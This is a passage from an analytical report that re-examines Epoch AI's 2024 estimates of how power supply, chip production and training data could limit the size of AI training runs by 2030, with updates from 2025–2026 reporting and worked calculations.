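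Google had already trained its Gemini models across multiple data centers, which EPRI reports were in separate metropolitan areas. To see whether the method would work across the whole country, Epoch AI looked at how long signals take to travel and how long it takes to send the gradients through the links.

The time signals take to travel between data centers does little to limit the size of the run. Light in optical fiber needs about 55 milliseconds to go around an 11,000 km loop connecting the main American data center regions. Combining the gradients takes two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the run could process about 1.4e16 tokens, which by the Chinchilla rule is enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP.

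The capacity of the links is a tighter constraint. For a model with *N* parameters, stored at 8 bits each, and links that carry *F* bits per second, one round of combining gradients takes

*t* = 2 × 8*N* / *F* + 2*L*

where *L* is the time for a signal to go around the loop. The first term is the time needed to send the data, and it grows with the size of the model. A bigger model therefore has time for fewer updates, even though the Chinchilla rule says it should see more tokens.

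When sending the data takes much longer than the travel time, the second term can be ignored and the equation has a simple solution. In a run of length *T* with *B* tokens per batch, the number of tokens is *BT*/*t*. Setting this equal to 20*N* gives *N*² = *BTF*/320, and since compute is 120*N*², the largest run is

0.375 × *B* × *T* × *F*

Doubling the capacity of the links therefore doubles the largest possible run. One of the best network switches available in 2024 could carry 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second. With one such switch at each link, a model of 16 trillion parameters would need about 5 seconds per update, and a 300-day run would reach only 3e28 FLOP.

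But a link can use many switches side by side. Epoch AI thought 8 to 32 per link was achievable, based on one of Google's existing networks. It also expected switch capacity to keep growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year, reaching 380 to 850 terabits per second per switch by 2030. It estimated that links could then carry 4 to 20 petabits (thousand terabits) per second, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Even the bottom of that range is above the on-trend size, so the links would limit only the runs near the top of the power range.

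Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centers, each beside an existing gas plant between Illinois and Georgia. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The sites would have over 10 GW in total and be connected by 4,800 km of fiber. With 2025 chips, the network could complete a training run of 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days.

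The hypothetical model had 72 trillion parameters and used 4 trillion of them for each token. Newer research suggested that batches could contain perhaps 1.1 billion tokens, rather than the 60 million assumed in 2024. That leaves about 4.8 seconds for each batch. The gradients could be combined in 0.22 seconds over links of 6 petabits per second, so training would take less than 5% longer even if the chips stood idle during that time.

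The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers. Epoch AI did not claim that the owners of these 23 plants would sell the power. It expected developers to prefer large campuses as long as they could get them, since a scattered network has more points of failure and needs permits in many states. Its main conclusion was that a shortage of multi-gigawatt sites would probably not slow the growth of training much.

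That makes the total supply of power more important than the supply at any one location. Someone still has to provide 10 GW, and the design depends on existing plants having spare output most of the time. Some evidence supports this. Grids are built for a few hours of peak demand, and Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which Norris and colleagues found room for 76 GW of new data centers on the American grid if those centers cut their consumption for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year. A pause of that length would be a small loss for a training run lasting months.

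### Whether developers can build their own supply

The estimate of 8 GW assumes that the growth forecasts of 2024 are correct. But a company prepared to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a training run could also pay for new power plants, so Epoch AI worked out what those plants would cost.

A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions. One H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, so its part of the plant costs roughly $1,500 to $4,000. Running the chip for 270 days takes about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, which at a generous 17 cents each comes to nearly $2,000. The chip itself costs about $30,000. In the more expensive case, power therefore adds

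($4,000 + $2,000) / $30,000 = 20%

By 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips, a higher proportion than in 2024. Computing power per dollar doubles every two years, so it grows eightfold in six years, while computing power per watt doubles every three years and grows only fourfold. A dollar's worth of chips in 2030 will therefore need twice as much electricity as in 2024. The cost of power is substantial but affordable, and the 40% figure overstates it somewhat, because it counts the full cost of a power plant against one generation of chips when the plant will outlast several.

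The United States has built power plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, not counting permits. Epoch AI thought a developer who planned three to five years ahead and was willing to pay for new power stations could get far more power than the forecasts implied, although going beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort.

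Epoch AI assumed that the supply of electricity would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, because faster growth would face obstacles beyond building the power plants themselves. New transmission lines take about ten years and often meet political opposition. Plants were waiting an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid, and transformers, which change the voltage so that power can travel along the lines, could take two years to arrive. Extra gas plants would need more drilling and more pipelines. A large expansion of gas would also conflict with the federal government's target of carbon-free electricity by 2035 and with the climate pledges of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Developers could not easily outbid other customers for existing power, since regulators oversee what utilities charge.

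The delays Epoch AI described have generally become worse. The median wait for a grid connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to the magazine Works in Progress. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report that gas turbines and the transformers that connect a plant to the grid take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to over 20 GW by the end of the decade, which must also serve homes and factories. They forecast that American data centers will add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They calculate that the country's spare capacity, beyond the reserves grid operators must keep, will be gone by 2027.

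Developers have responded by avoiding the grid and installing gas turbines, engines or fuel cells on site. This is called behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Less than a year later, OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing load and no grid connection, powered by more than 500 gas engines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes that project and counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026.

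Developers readily accept an expensive or inefficient power plant if it starts up sooner, because the potential returns are so high. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an off-grid data center costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing load. That is $5,000 per kilowatt, far above $900, partly because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for the same gigawatt costs about $30 billion, so building the plant adds about 17%. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a lab selling access to its models could earn that back in about 20 days.

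The climate pledges have not been much of an obstacle either. A study by the research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned American data centers would have their own power, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Ostrovsky estimates that nonrenewable sources supplied about 65% of data centers' power in 2026, up from 60% in 2020.

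Local opposition and permits are a bigger problem. An air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the fastest states. xAI avoided this wait at Colossus 2 by putting the data center in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which allowed temporary turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. Permit delays forced Oracle to switch one large project from gas turbines to fuel cells, and pipeline delays also held up the project. New York placed a moratorium on new data centers in 2026.

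Orders also far exceed the capacity of working plants. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of American computing load by the end of 2026, and the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that satellite tracking shows many of the on-site gas projects still at an early stage. Some of the generators on order are spares. The Texas campus has over 2.1 GW of engines for its 1.4 GW of computing, and at that ratio 75 GW of equipment would support about 50 GW of computing. That is still more than the 30 GW Epoch AI allowed for all American AI in 2030, even without counting data centers connected to the grid.

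Horton (2026), a former British government energy official, doubts in *AI is going to run out of power* that building on site can avoid the bottlenecks for long. She points out that a large private network needs the same made-to-order high-voltage transformers as the grid, and that these have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Manufacturers are wary of expanding because factories closed when the last American building boom ended in the early 2000s. She also cites Bloomberg's finding that only a third of the 12 GW of campuses planned for 2026 was under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider such reports of delays overblown.

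Horton's argument is strongest for the 2030s, when continued growth would require hundreds of gigawatts. For 2030 itself, a lot depends on how long equipment takes to arrive. If transformers take three to four years, developers can still order them in late 2026 for sites that open in 2030. If they take five, the supply for 2030 will depend on transformers already on order.

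## The limit set by chip production

Epoch AI estimated that chip production could allow one company to use about 100 million H100-equivalents in a single training run by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The 80% interval was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. The central estimate is more than four times the 2e29 FLOP that the largest run would reach if training compute kept growing on trend.

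Production in 2024 was a long way from that level. Nvidia was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year. A lab that got a quarter of 2 million and trained for six months could reach 6e27 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the on-trend size. If one lab could get 20% of the supply, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for an on-trend run in 2030. (By coincidence, this is also the number that Epoch AI ended up with for a single run.)

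### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and prints many copies of a processor on it, called dies. A wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies. AI chips need TSMC's leading-edge processes, the newest generations of its technology, which have names such as 5nm and 3nm, with smaller numbers for newer processes.

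The die also needs memory that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The H100 shown in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* has one processor die with six memory stacks around it, although most versions use only five.

The last step, advanced packaging, joins the die to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Analysts also measure packaging capacity in wafers, but a CoWoS wafer carries whole packages, so it is not interchangeable with a wafer of dies.

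Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before it ships. A finished chip needs dies, memory and packaging, so chip output can grow only as fast as the scarcest of the three.

### Why packaging and memory were scarcer than wafers

Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 5nm and 3nm processes by estimated wafer prices and concluded that the company was making about 180,000 of these wafers a month at the start of 2024, or 2.2 million a year. Two million H100s need only about 71,000:

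2 million ÷ 28 ≈ 71,000 wafers

That was about 5% of TSMC's 5nm capacity. The rest went into phones, computers and other products whose makers earned less per wafer, so Nvidia could probably outbid them if it needed more. One customer had taken most of a process's capacity before, when Apple bought around 90% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2023.

Data center chips already used most of the available packaging capacity, leaving little to spare. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, was 14,000–15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and was projected to reach 33,000–35,000 a year later. The company planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Expanding faster was difficult because a packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

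Memory makers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they would produce until 2026. They expected to produce two to three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, but largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which they could not do indefinitely. For the longer term, SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 60% a year, and one analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year.

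Recent expansions of CoWoS had ranged from 30% to 100% a year, and Epoch AI used this range for growth in the number of dies going into AI chips. It compared the range with two sales forecasts. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year for five years, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% in units after allowing for rising prices. AMD's forecast of 70% a year for data center chips became about 60%. Both are in the lower half of the range, but they reflect expected sales, so production could grow faster if customers were willing to pay for more.

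Epoch AI also projected the supply of leading-edge wafers to check whether enough dies could be made. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. If spending grew 50% a year, in line with AI demand, capacity would grow 27% a year at the same ratio. Epoch AI used a lower range of 5% to 20% a year for leading-edge wafers. Starting from 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month, TSMC would make 10 to 37 million in total by 2030. Epoch AI expected about 20% of them to go to data center GPUs.

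### Working through the median

The 9e29 FLOP estimate came from a simulation, but a calculation using middle values for the inputs comes close. The geometric mean of 30% and 100% growth is about 60%. Epoch AI assumed that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. The table starts with the 2.3 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2024, adds 2 million H100s during that year, and then applies both growth rates.

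| Year | H100-sized dies made (millions) | Speed of each (H100 = 1) | Capacity added (million H100-equivalents) | World stock at year end (million H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 2026 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| 2027 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 44 |
| 2028 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 56 | 100 |
| 2029 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 130 | 230 |
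| 2030 | 33.6 | 8.9 | 299 | 529 |

More than half of the final stock dates from 2030 itself, so it matters a lot when in the year the run takes place. In the middle of 2030 the stock would be about 350 million. One company's run could use 26% of that:

350 million × 26% ≈ 91 million H100-equivalents

The geometric middle of a two-month and a nine-month run is about 4.2 months, or 11.2 million seconds. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization:

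91 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 11.2 million s ≈ 8e29 FLOP

The same calculation gives 9e29 FLOP with Epoch AI's rounder figure of 100 million chips. The central estimate therefore assumes a run of just over four months, and a six-month run on those chips would reach 1.3e30 FLOP.

The result depends heavily on how fast output grows. The next table keeps the other inputs the same:

| Growth in dies per year | World stock in mid-2030 (million H100-equivalents) | Available to one run (million H100-equivalents) | Largest run (FLOP) |
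| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 135 | 35 | 3e29 |
| 60% | 350 | 91 | 8e29 |
| 100% | 1,030 | 270 | 2.4e30 |

Even at the slowest growth rate, there are enough chips for the on-trend run, unless the company also gets a small share of them or trains only briefly. With 30% growth, a 16% share and a two-month run, the total falls to 9e28 FLOP, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

The dies in the first table add up to 86 million, which would take about 3.1 million wafers. The middle of Epoch AI's projected wafer supply is about 19 million, so AI chips would use 16% of it, close to the expected 20%. If AI chip output doubled every year, the top of the growth range, it would take about 9 million wafers. That is nearly half the supply and well above the expected share. The simulation capped production at the total supply rather than at 20% of it, which is why Epoch AI found that wafers made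 little difference by 2030.

The growth in speed is more open to question. Some newer chips are faster partly because they contain more silicon. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two dies in one package. If some of the 44% comes from adding dies, multiplying it by the growth in the number of dies counts the same silicon twice. But 44% is lower than the growth of about 60% a year that Epoch AI reports for performance per chip since 2015. That growth came partly from calculating with less precise numbers, and there is little room left to reduce precision further.

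### What TSMC could make if it made only AI chips

Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which all of TSMC's capacity at 5nm and below went to GPUs from 2024 to 2030. The largest feasible training run would then be 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. Epoch AI calls this an order-of-magnitude increase, but it seems closer to fivefold. AI chips would get 100% of the wafers instead of 20%, and five times the original estimate of 9e29 FLOP is 4.5e30, the geometric middle of the new range.

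This is an upper bound on what the projected wafers could support, and it would be very hard to reach. TSMC would have to stop making leading-edge chips for phones and computers, and packaging and HBM production would have to grow enough to use about 530 million dies. The bound is useful mainly because it separates what the world's most advanced chip factories could make from how much of their output AI developers will get, which depends partly on price.

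### How much factories have made since 2024

If die output grows 30% a year and chips get 44% faster each year, the computing capacity added each year will be about 1.9 times (1.3 × 1.44) what was added the year before. If die output doubles every year, the multiple is about 2.9.

Actual growth has been in the upper half of that range. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from around sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sales rose sharply. If chips got 44% faster each year, the number of dies has grown about 74% a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before a new generation of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its latest generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

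Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these figures, have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, and the figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate is above the 2.9-fold maximum in the 2024 range, but it describes the total stock and includes the surge of 2023. Over time, the stock can grow only as fast as the additions to it grow, so the 2.5-fold figure is the better guide to the rest of the decade.

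Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than twice the table's median projection of 8.9 million. The difference is partly because the table starts from H100 sales alone and leaves out other chips made in 2024. New chips take a quarter or two to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were in use.

About 13 million of the 20 million were sold during 2025. If annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will be about 53 million at the end of 2026 and about 345 million at the end of 2028, a year and a half before the median projection reaches that level. News from 2026 is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. It also estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those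 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the number analysts had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

On these numbers, chip supply should be enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP well before 2030. The 16 million H100-equivalents needed for a six-month run would be 26% of the world's stock in early 2027. If one company could use only 10% of the stock, it would have to wait until early 2028. The hardest case is a two-month run by a company with a 10% share, which requires a world stock of 480 million. The stock would reach that level during 2029 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, or around the middle of 2030 if it grew 1.9-fold a year, the bottom of the 2024 range.

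Growth at this pace is expensive. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Together, these rates would increase the amount of computing bought about 2.2-fold a year, a little below the recent rate. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after that.

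### Which input is scarcest now

Packaging capacity has grown faster than TSMC planned. Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes Taiwanese reporting, gives a forecast of 130,000 for the end of 2026. That would be a ninefold increase in three years, or slightly more than doubling each year, which is at the top of the range Epoch AI assumed.

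TSMC's packaging capacity may grow more slowly over the next few years. According to AsiaAI.FYI, TSMC's target for 2028 is 260,000 wafers a month, which means growth of about 40% a year if TSMC reaches it at the end of that year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market rumors that growth will be somewhat faster at first. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so TSMC still has time to change its plans for 2030.

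The expansion moved the bottleneck elsewhere for a while. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM after that. In the second half of 2025, the four largest American chip designers used nearly all the world's HBM, because they were making more chips and each chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much as the previous generation's H200.

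American export controls had briefly increased the supply available to these companies. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers other than the four designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before new restrictions took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. The restrictions then largely closed the Chinese market, but the four designers were soon buying the HBM that had been going there.

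Micron estimated that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. That was faster than the 60% annual growth SK Hynix had projected, though higher prices may account for some of it. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI. All three suppliers had effectively sold out by the spring of 2026, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

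Packaging was short again by mid-2026, if the earlier shortage had ever ended. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Such shortages are compatible with very fast growth in supply, because demand has grown even faster. But they suggest that manufacturing capacity, rather than a lack of customers, has limited that growth.

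The 2024 analysis has held up least well on leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 12% of the 2025 supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. That is about 400,000 wafers, enough for 11 million H100-sized dies, but the table above lists only 3.2 million dies for that year.

The same figures provide a rough test of the assumption about speed. Those 11 million dies added about 13 million H100-equivalents of capacity, so each was only about 1.2 times as fast as an H100, while the table assumes 1.4 times. The comparison is imprecise because some dies were still in inventory and not all are the size of an H100's, but it supports the suspicion that part of the 44% comes from putting more silicon in each chip. If so, the industry will need more wafers to reach the same computing power.

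If the number of dies grew 60% a year from the 2025 level, AI chips would need about 4.2 million wafers in 2030. At the growth rates of 5% to 20% that Epoch AI assumed, the total supply would be 4.3 to 8.3 million, so AI would take between half and nearly all of it. If the number of dies doubled every year, AI would need about 13 million wafers, more than the projected supply. Wafer supply could therefore rule out the top of the 2024 range, even though it barely affected the original simulation.

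There are signs that this pressure has begun. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the 3nm process, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity for 3nm, the newer 2nm, and packaging. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecasts in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) that the industry will ship 26 million high-end AI chips for data centers in 2027. If each has one or two H100-sized dies, they will need 0.9 to 1.9 million wafers, which would be 19% to 38% of the supply even if supply grows 20% a year from 2025.

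AI chips already use almost all CoWoS and HBM production, but AI companies can still get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. This makes the 20% share that Epoch AI expected for data center GPUs seem too low for the end of the decade. It also makes further growth depend more on how quickly TSMC builds factories. TSMC is building some in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its production is still in Taiwan, and the 2024 projection does not separately account for an interruption there.

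## The limit set by training data

Epoch AI estimated that the data available in 2030 would support a training run of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The top of this range is more than 3,000 times the bottom, compared with 100 times for power and 50 times for chips.

The data interval is so wide partly because run size depends on the square of the number of tokens:

compute = 0.3 × tokens²

Twice as much data allows a training run four times as large, so an error in the estimated stock of data has a squared effect on the estimated size of the largest run. Epoch AI's range for the stock was 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The top of that range is about 50 times the bottom, which is no wider than the range for chips, but after squaring, the largest run varies by a factor of about 2,600. The report's summary instead gives 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens,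 which doesn't quite match the FLOP figures.

### From web pages to a run size

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text the web contains, and later updated the paper with figures for 2024. They searched Google for 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew, and used the number of results to work out that Google had indexed about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

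250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for uncertainty in each input, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI rounded the median to 500 trillion, over 30 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That is enough for

0.3 × (500 trillion)² = 7.5e28 FLOP

If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the largest runs would reach that size around the end of 2029.

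Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. But a model can learn from the same text more than once. They cite experiments in which repeated passes were worth at most 3 to 15 times the original data, and they lowered this to 5 because later passes add little. Epoch AI used a factor of five for both filtering and repetition, so the two cancel out in its central estimate, and its 500 trillion tokens represent about 100 trillion good ones, each used five times.

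Epoch AI also expected the web to grow about 7% a year, or 50% by 2030. Even without images or video, that growth would raise the stock to 750 trillion tokens and the largest run to 1.7e29 FLOP, close to the on-trend size of 2e29.

Other sources of text are harder to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but training on them would seriously violate privacy, and different companies control the data. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

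Copyright could also shrink the stock of training data. Epoch AI expected copyright restrictions to lower the data's quality more than its quantity, since books and news are the sources most likely to be affected. Individual authors would struggle to enforce their rights, and large publishers could sell licenses, as The Atlantic and Vox Media had done with OpenAI.

### Counting images and video as text

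Epoch AI estimated that there are about 10 trillion images in the world and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. To add these to its estimate of text data, it had to decide how many text tokens each image or second of video is worth. It assumed that good encoders would eventually give each image a number of tokens proportional to the information it contains.

Existing encoders vary widely. Chameleon-34B, a model trained on both images and text, uses 1,024 tokens for an image, while one of the most compact encoders uses 32. The compact encoder chooses each token from 2¹¹ possibilities, and a typical text model chooses from 2¹⁶, so a text token can carry 16 bits of information to the encoder's 11:

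32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

This became Epoch AI's central guess, within a range of 2 to 290 that it called extremely rough. The low end comes from research suggesting that a 32-by-32-pixel image adds about as much information as two or three words. The high end comes from an encoder that uses 256 tokens per image and a larger set of possible tokens.

At 22 tokens each, images and video add 440 trillion tokens, which makes the total stock 1.9 times as large and the largest feasible run 3.5 times as large. Epoch AI wrote that images and video would allow runs ten times larger, but that would require images and video each to contribute as many tokens as text. With the 22-token figure, each contributes less than half that many. Audio would add only 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

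The table combines Epoch AI's central values and sets them beside its example of how the total could reach about 20 quadrillion tokens.

| Step | Central values | High-end example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text on the indexed web | 500 trillion tokens | 2 quadrillion tokens |
| Images and seconds of video | 20 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Tokens for each | 22 | 100 |
| Text, images and video together | 940 trillion tokens | 6 quadrillion tokens |
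| Growth by 2030 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Left after quality filtering | 20% | 20% |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 10 |
| Effective stock in 2030 | 1.4 quadrillion tokens | 24 quadrillion tokens |
| Largest run | 6e29 FLOP | 1.7e32 FLOP |

The conversion rate is a rough guess, and it has a very large effect on the estimate. If the other central values are unchanged, the effective stock in 2030 would be 810 trillion tokens at 2 tokens per image or second of video, and about 9.5 quadrillion at 290. The largest run would then range from 2e29 to 2.7e31 FLOP, a 136-fold difference. The amount of text doesn't depend on the rate, so a low rate reduces the total much less than a high rate increases it. This helps explain why the geometric midpoint of Epoch AI's interval, about 3.5e30 FLOP, is well above the 6e29 in the table.

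The amount of video is uncertain too. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that it also holds about 7% of all video, and estimated that all video was worth 1,350 trillion text tokens. Epoch AI took the same 7% as a sign that there isn't much more video elsewhere, and estimated about 220 trillion. But there could be a lot of other video if YouTube accounts for only 7% of traffic, so Epoch AI's 2024 estimate may be too low.

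A bigger doubt is whether images and video would improve a model as much as text does. Epoch AI found some evidence that training on speech and text together helps, but little research on how well learning transfers from one kind of data to another. In 2025 it noted that models still did worse than humans on visual questions simpler than the text questions they could answer. It expected developers to use much more visual data in the near term, but was unsure whether they would continue after that.

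### How sparse models use up data faster

These estimates assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many developers instead build sparse models, usually with a design called mixture-of-experts, which divides much of the model into "experts" and activates only a few of them for each token. The compute needed per token then depends on the number of active parameters, so a sparse model can train on more tokens than a dense model of the same total size with the same amount of compute.

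If a sparse model activated a tenth of its parameters and trained on 20 tokens for every parameter, active or not, it would use up 500 trillion tokens in a run of 7.5e27 FLOP. A dense model could use ten times as much compute on the same data. Epoch AI mentioned this in a note but left it out of the estimate because researchers did not yet understand well how sparse models scale.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with 0% to 98% of their experts inactive. For a given amount of compute, sparser models made better predictions. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, and they trained on more tokens.

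In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) used these results to argue that text will run out much sooner than the Chinchilla rule suggests. By his reading, a model that activates one expert in 8 should train on about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that activates one in 32 should train on about six times as many. He multiplied these factors by the roughly 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had found for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, to get about 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

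| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Largest run on 500 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, Chinchilla rule | 20 | 7.5e28 | 820 trillion |
| Dense, Meta's ratio held constant | 40 | 3.8e28 | 1,150 trillion |
| One expert in 8 active | 120 | 1.3e28 | 2,000 trillion |
| One expert in 32 active | 240 | 6.3e27 | 2,800 trillion |

At the highest ratio, a run of 4e27 FLOP, which Nesov expected to be possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout had disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Five passes over the larger dataset would give 200 trillion, which he thought would almost be enough. A run of 5e28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion, which he doubted would work well.

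Training runs in 2026 have not been quite that large. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A run of that size needs 58 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule and 200 trillion at Nesov's highest ratio. Five passes over a dataset the size of Llama 4 Scout's would have supplied enough tokens even at that ratio.

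The October 2025 design for a training network of 23 data centers assumes a hypothetical model with 4 trillion active parameters. Training it with 5e28 FLOP would take about 2,100 trillion tokens, roughly four times the 2024 estimate's figure for web text, 500 trillion.

Overtraining, or giving a small model extra tokens, also uses up data faster. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest runs to exhaust public text in 2028, at about 5e28 FLOP. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, they would run out a year earlier, at about 6e27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, faster than the 2- to 2.2-fold the rule requires when compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

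Nesov's exact ratios are uncertain because he applied results from Abnar and colleagues, who used at most 1e21 FLOP, to runs millions of times larger. The direction of the effect is better supported. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found with new training runs that greater sparsity lowered the best number of active parameters at all five compute budgets tested.

However, developers can choose how sparse a model is. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) concludes that denser models preserve reasoning ability better when data is limited, while sparser ones do better when data is plentiful. A developer short of data could therefore train a denser model, and 500 trillion tokens would still support a run of 7.5e28 FLOP. Sparse models make data scarce sooner, but they do not reduce the largest feasible run.

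### Whether a shortage of data prevents larger runs

A developer without enough data can still carry out a larger run by training a bigger model on the same tokens, which is not possible without enough chips or electricity. Epoch AI calls this undertraining and set it aside in a note for simplicity. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the report, told Fortune (2024) that if you run short of data, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore." The size of that loss of efficiency can be estimated.

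In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model's avoidable error is the sum of the model-size term and the data term. If both exponents are 0.35, the two terms are equal at the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Making the model *k* times larger without adding data then leaves this fraction of the avoidable error:

(*k*^(−0.35) + 1) / 2

Growing the model and the data together, with the same total compute, leaves *k*^(−0.175).

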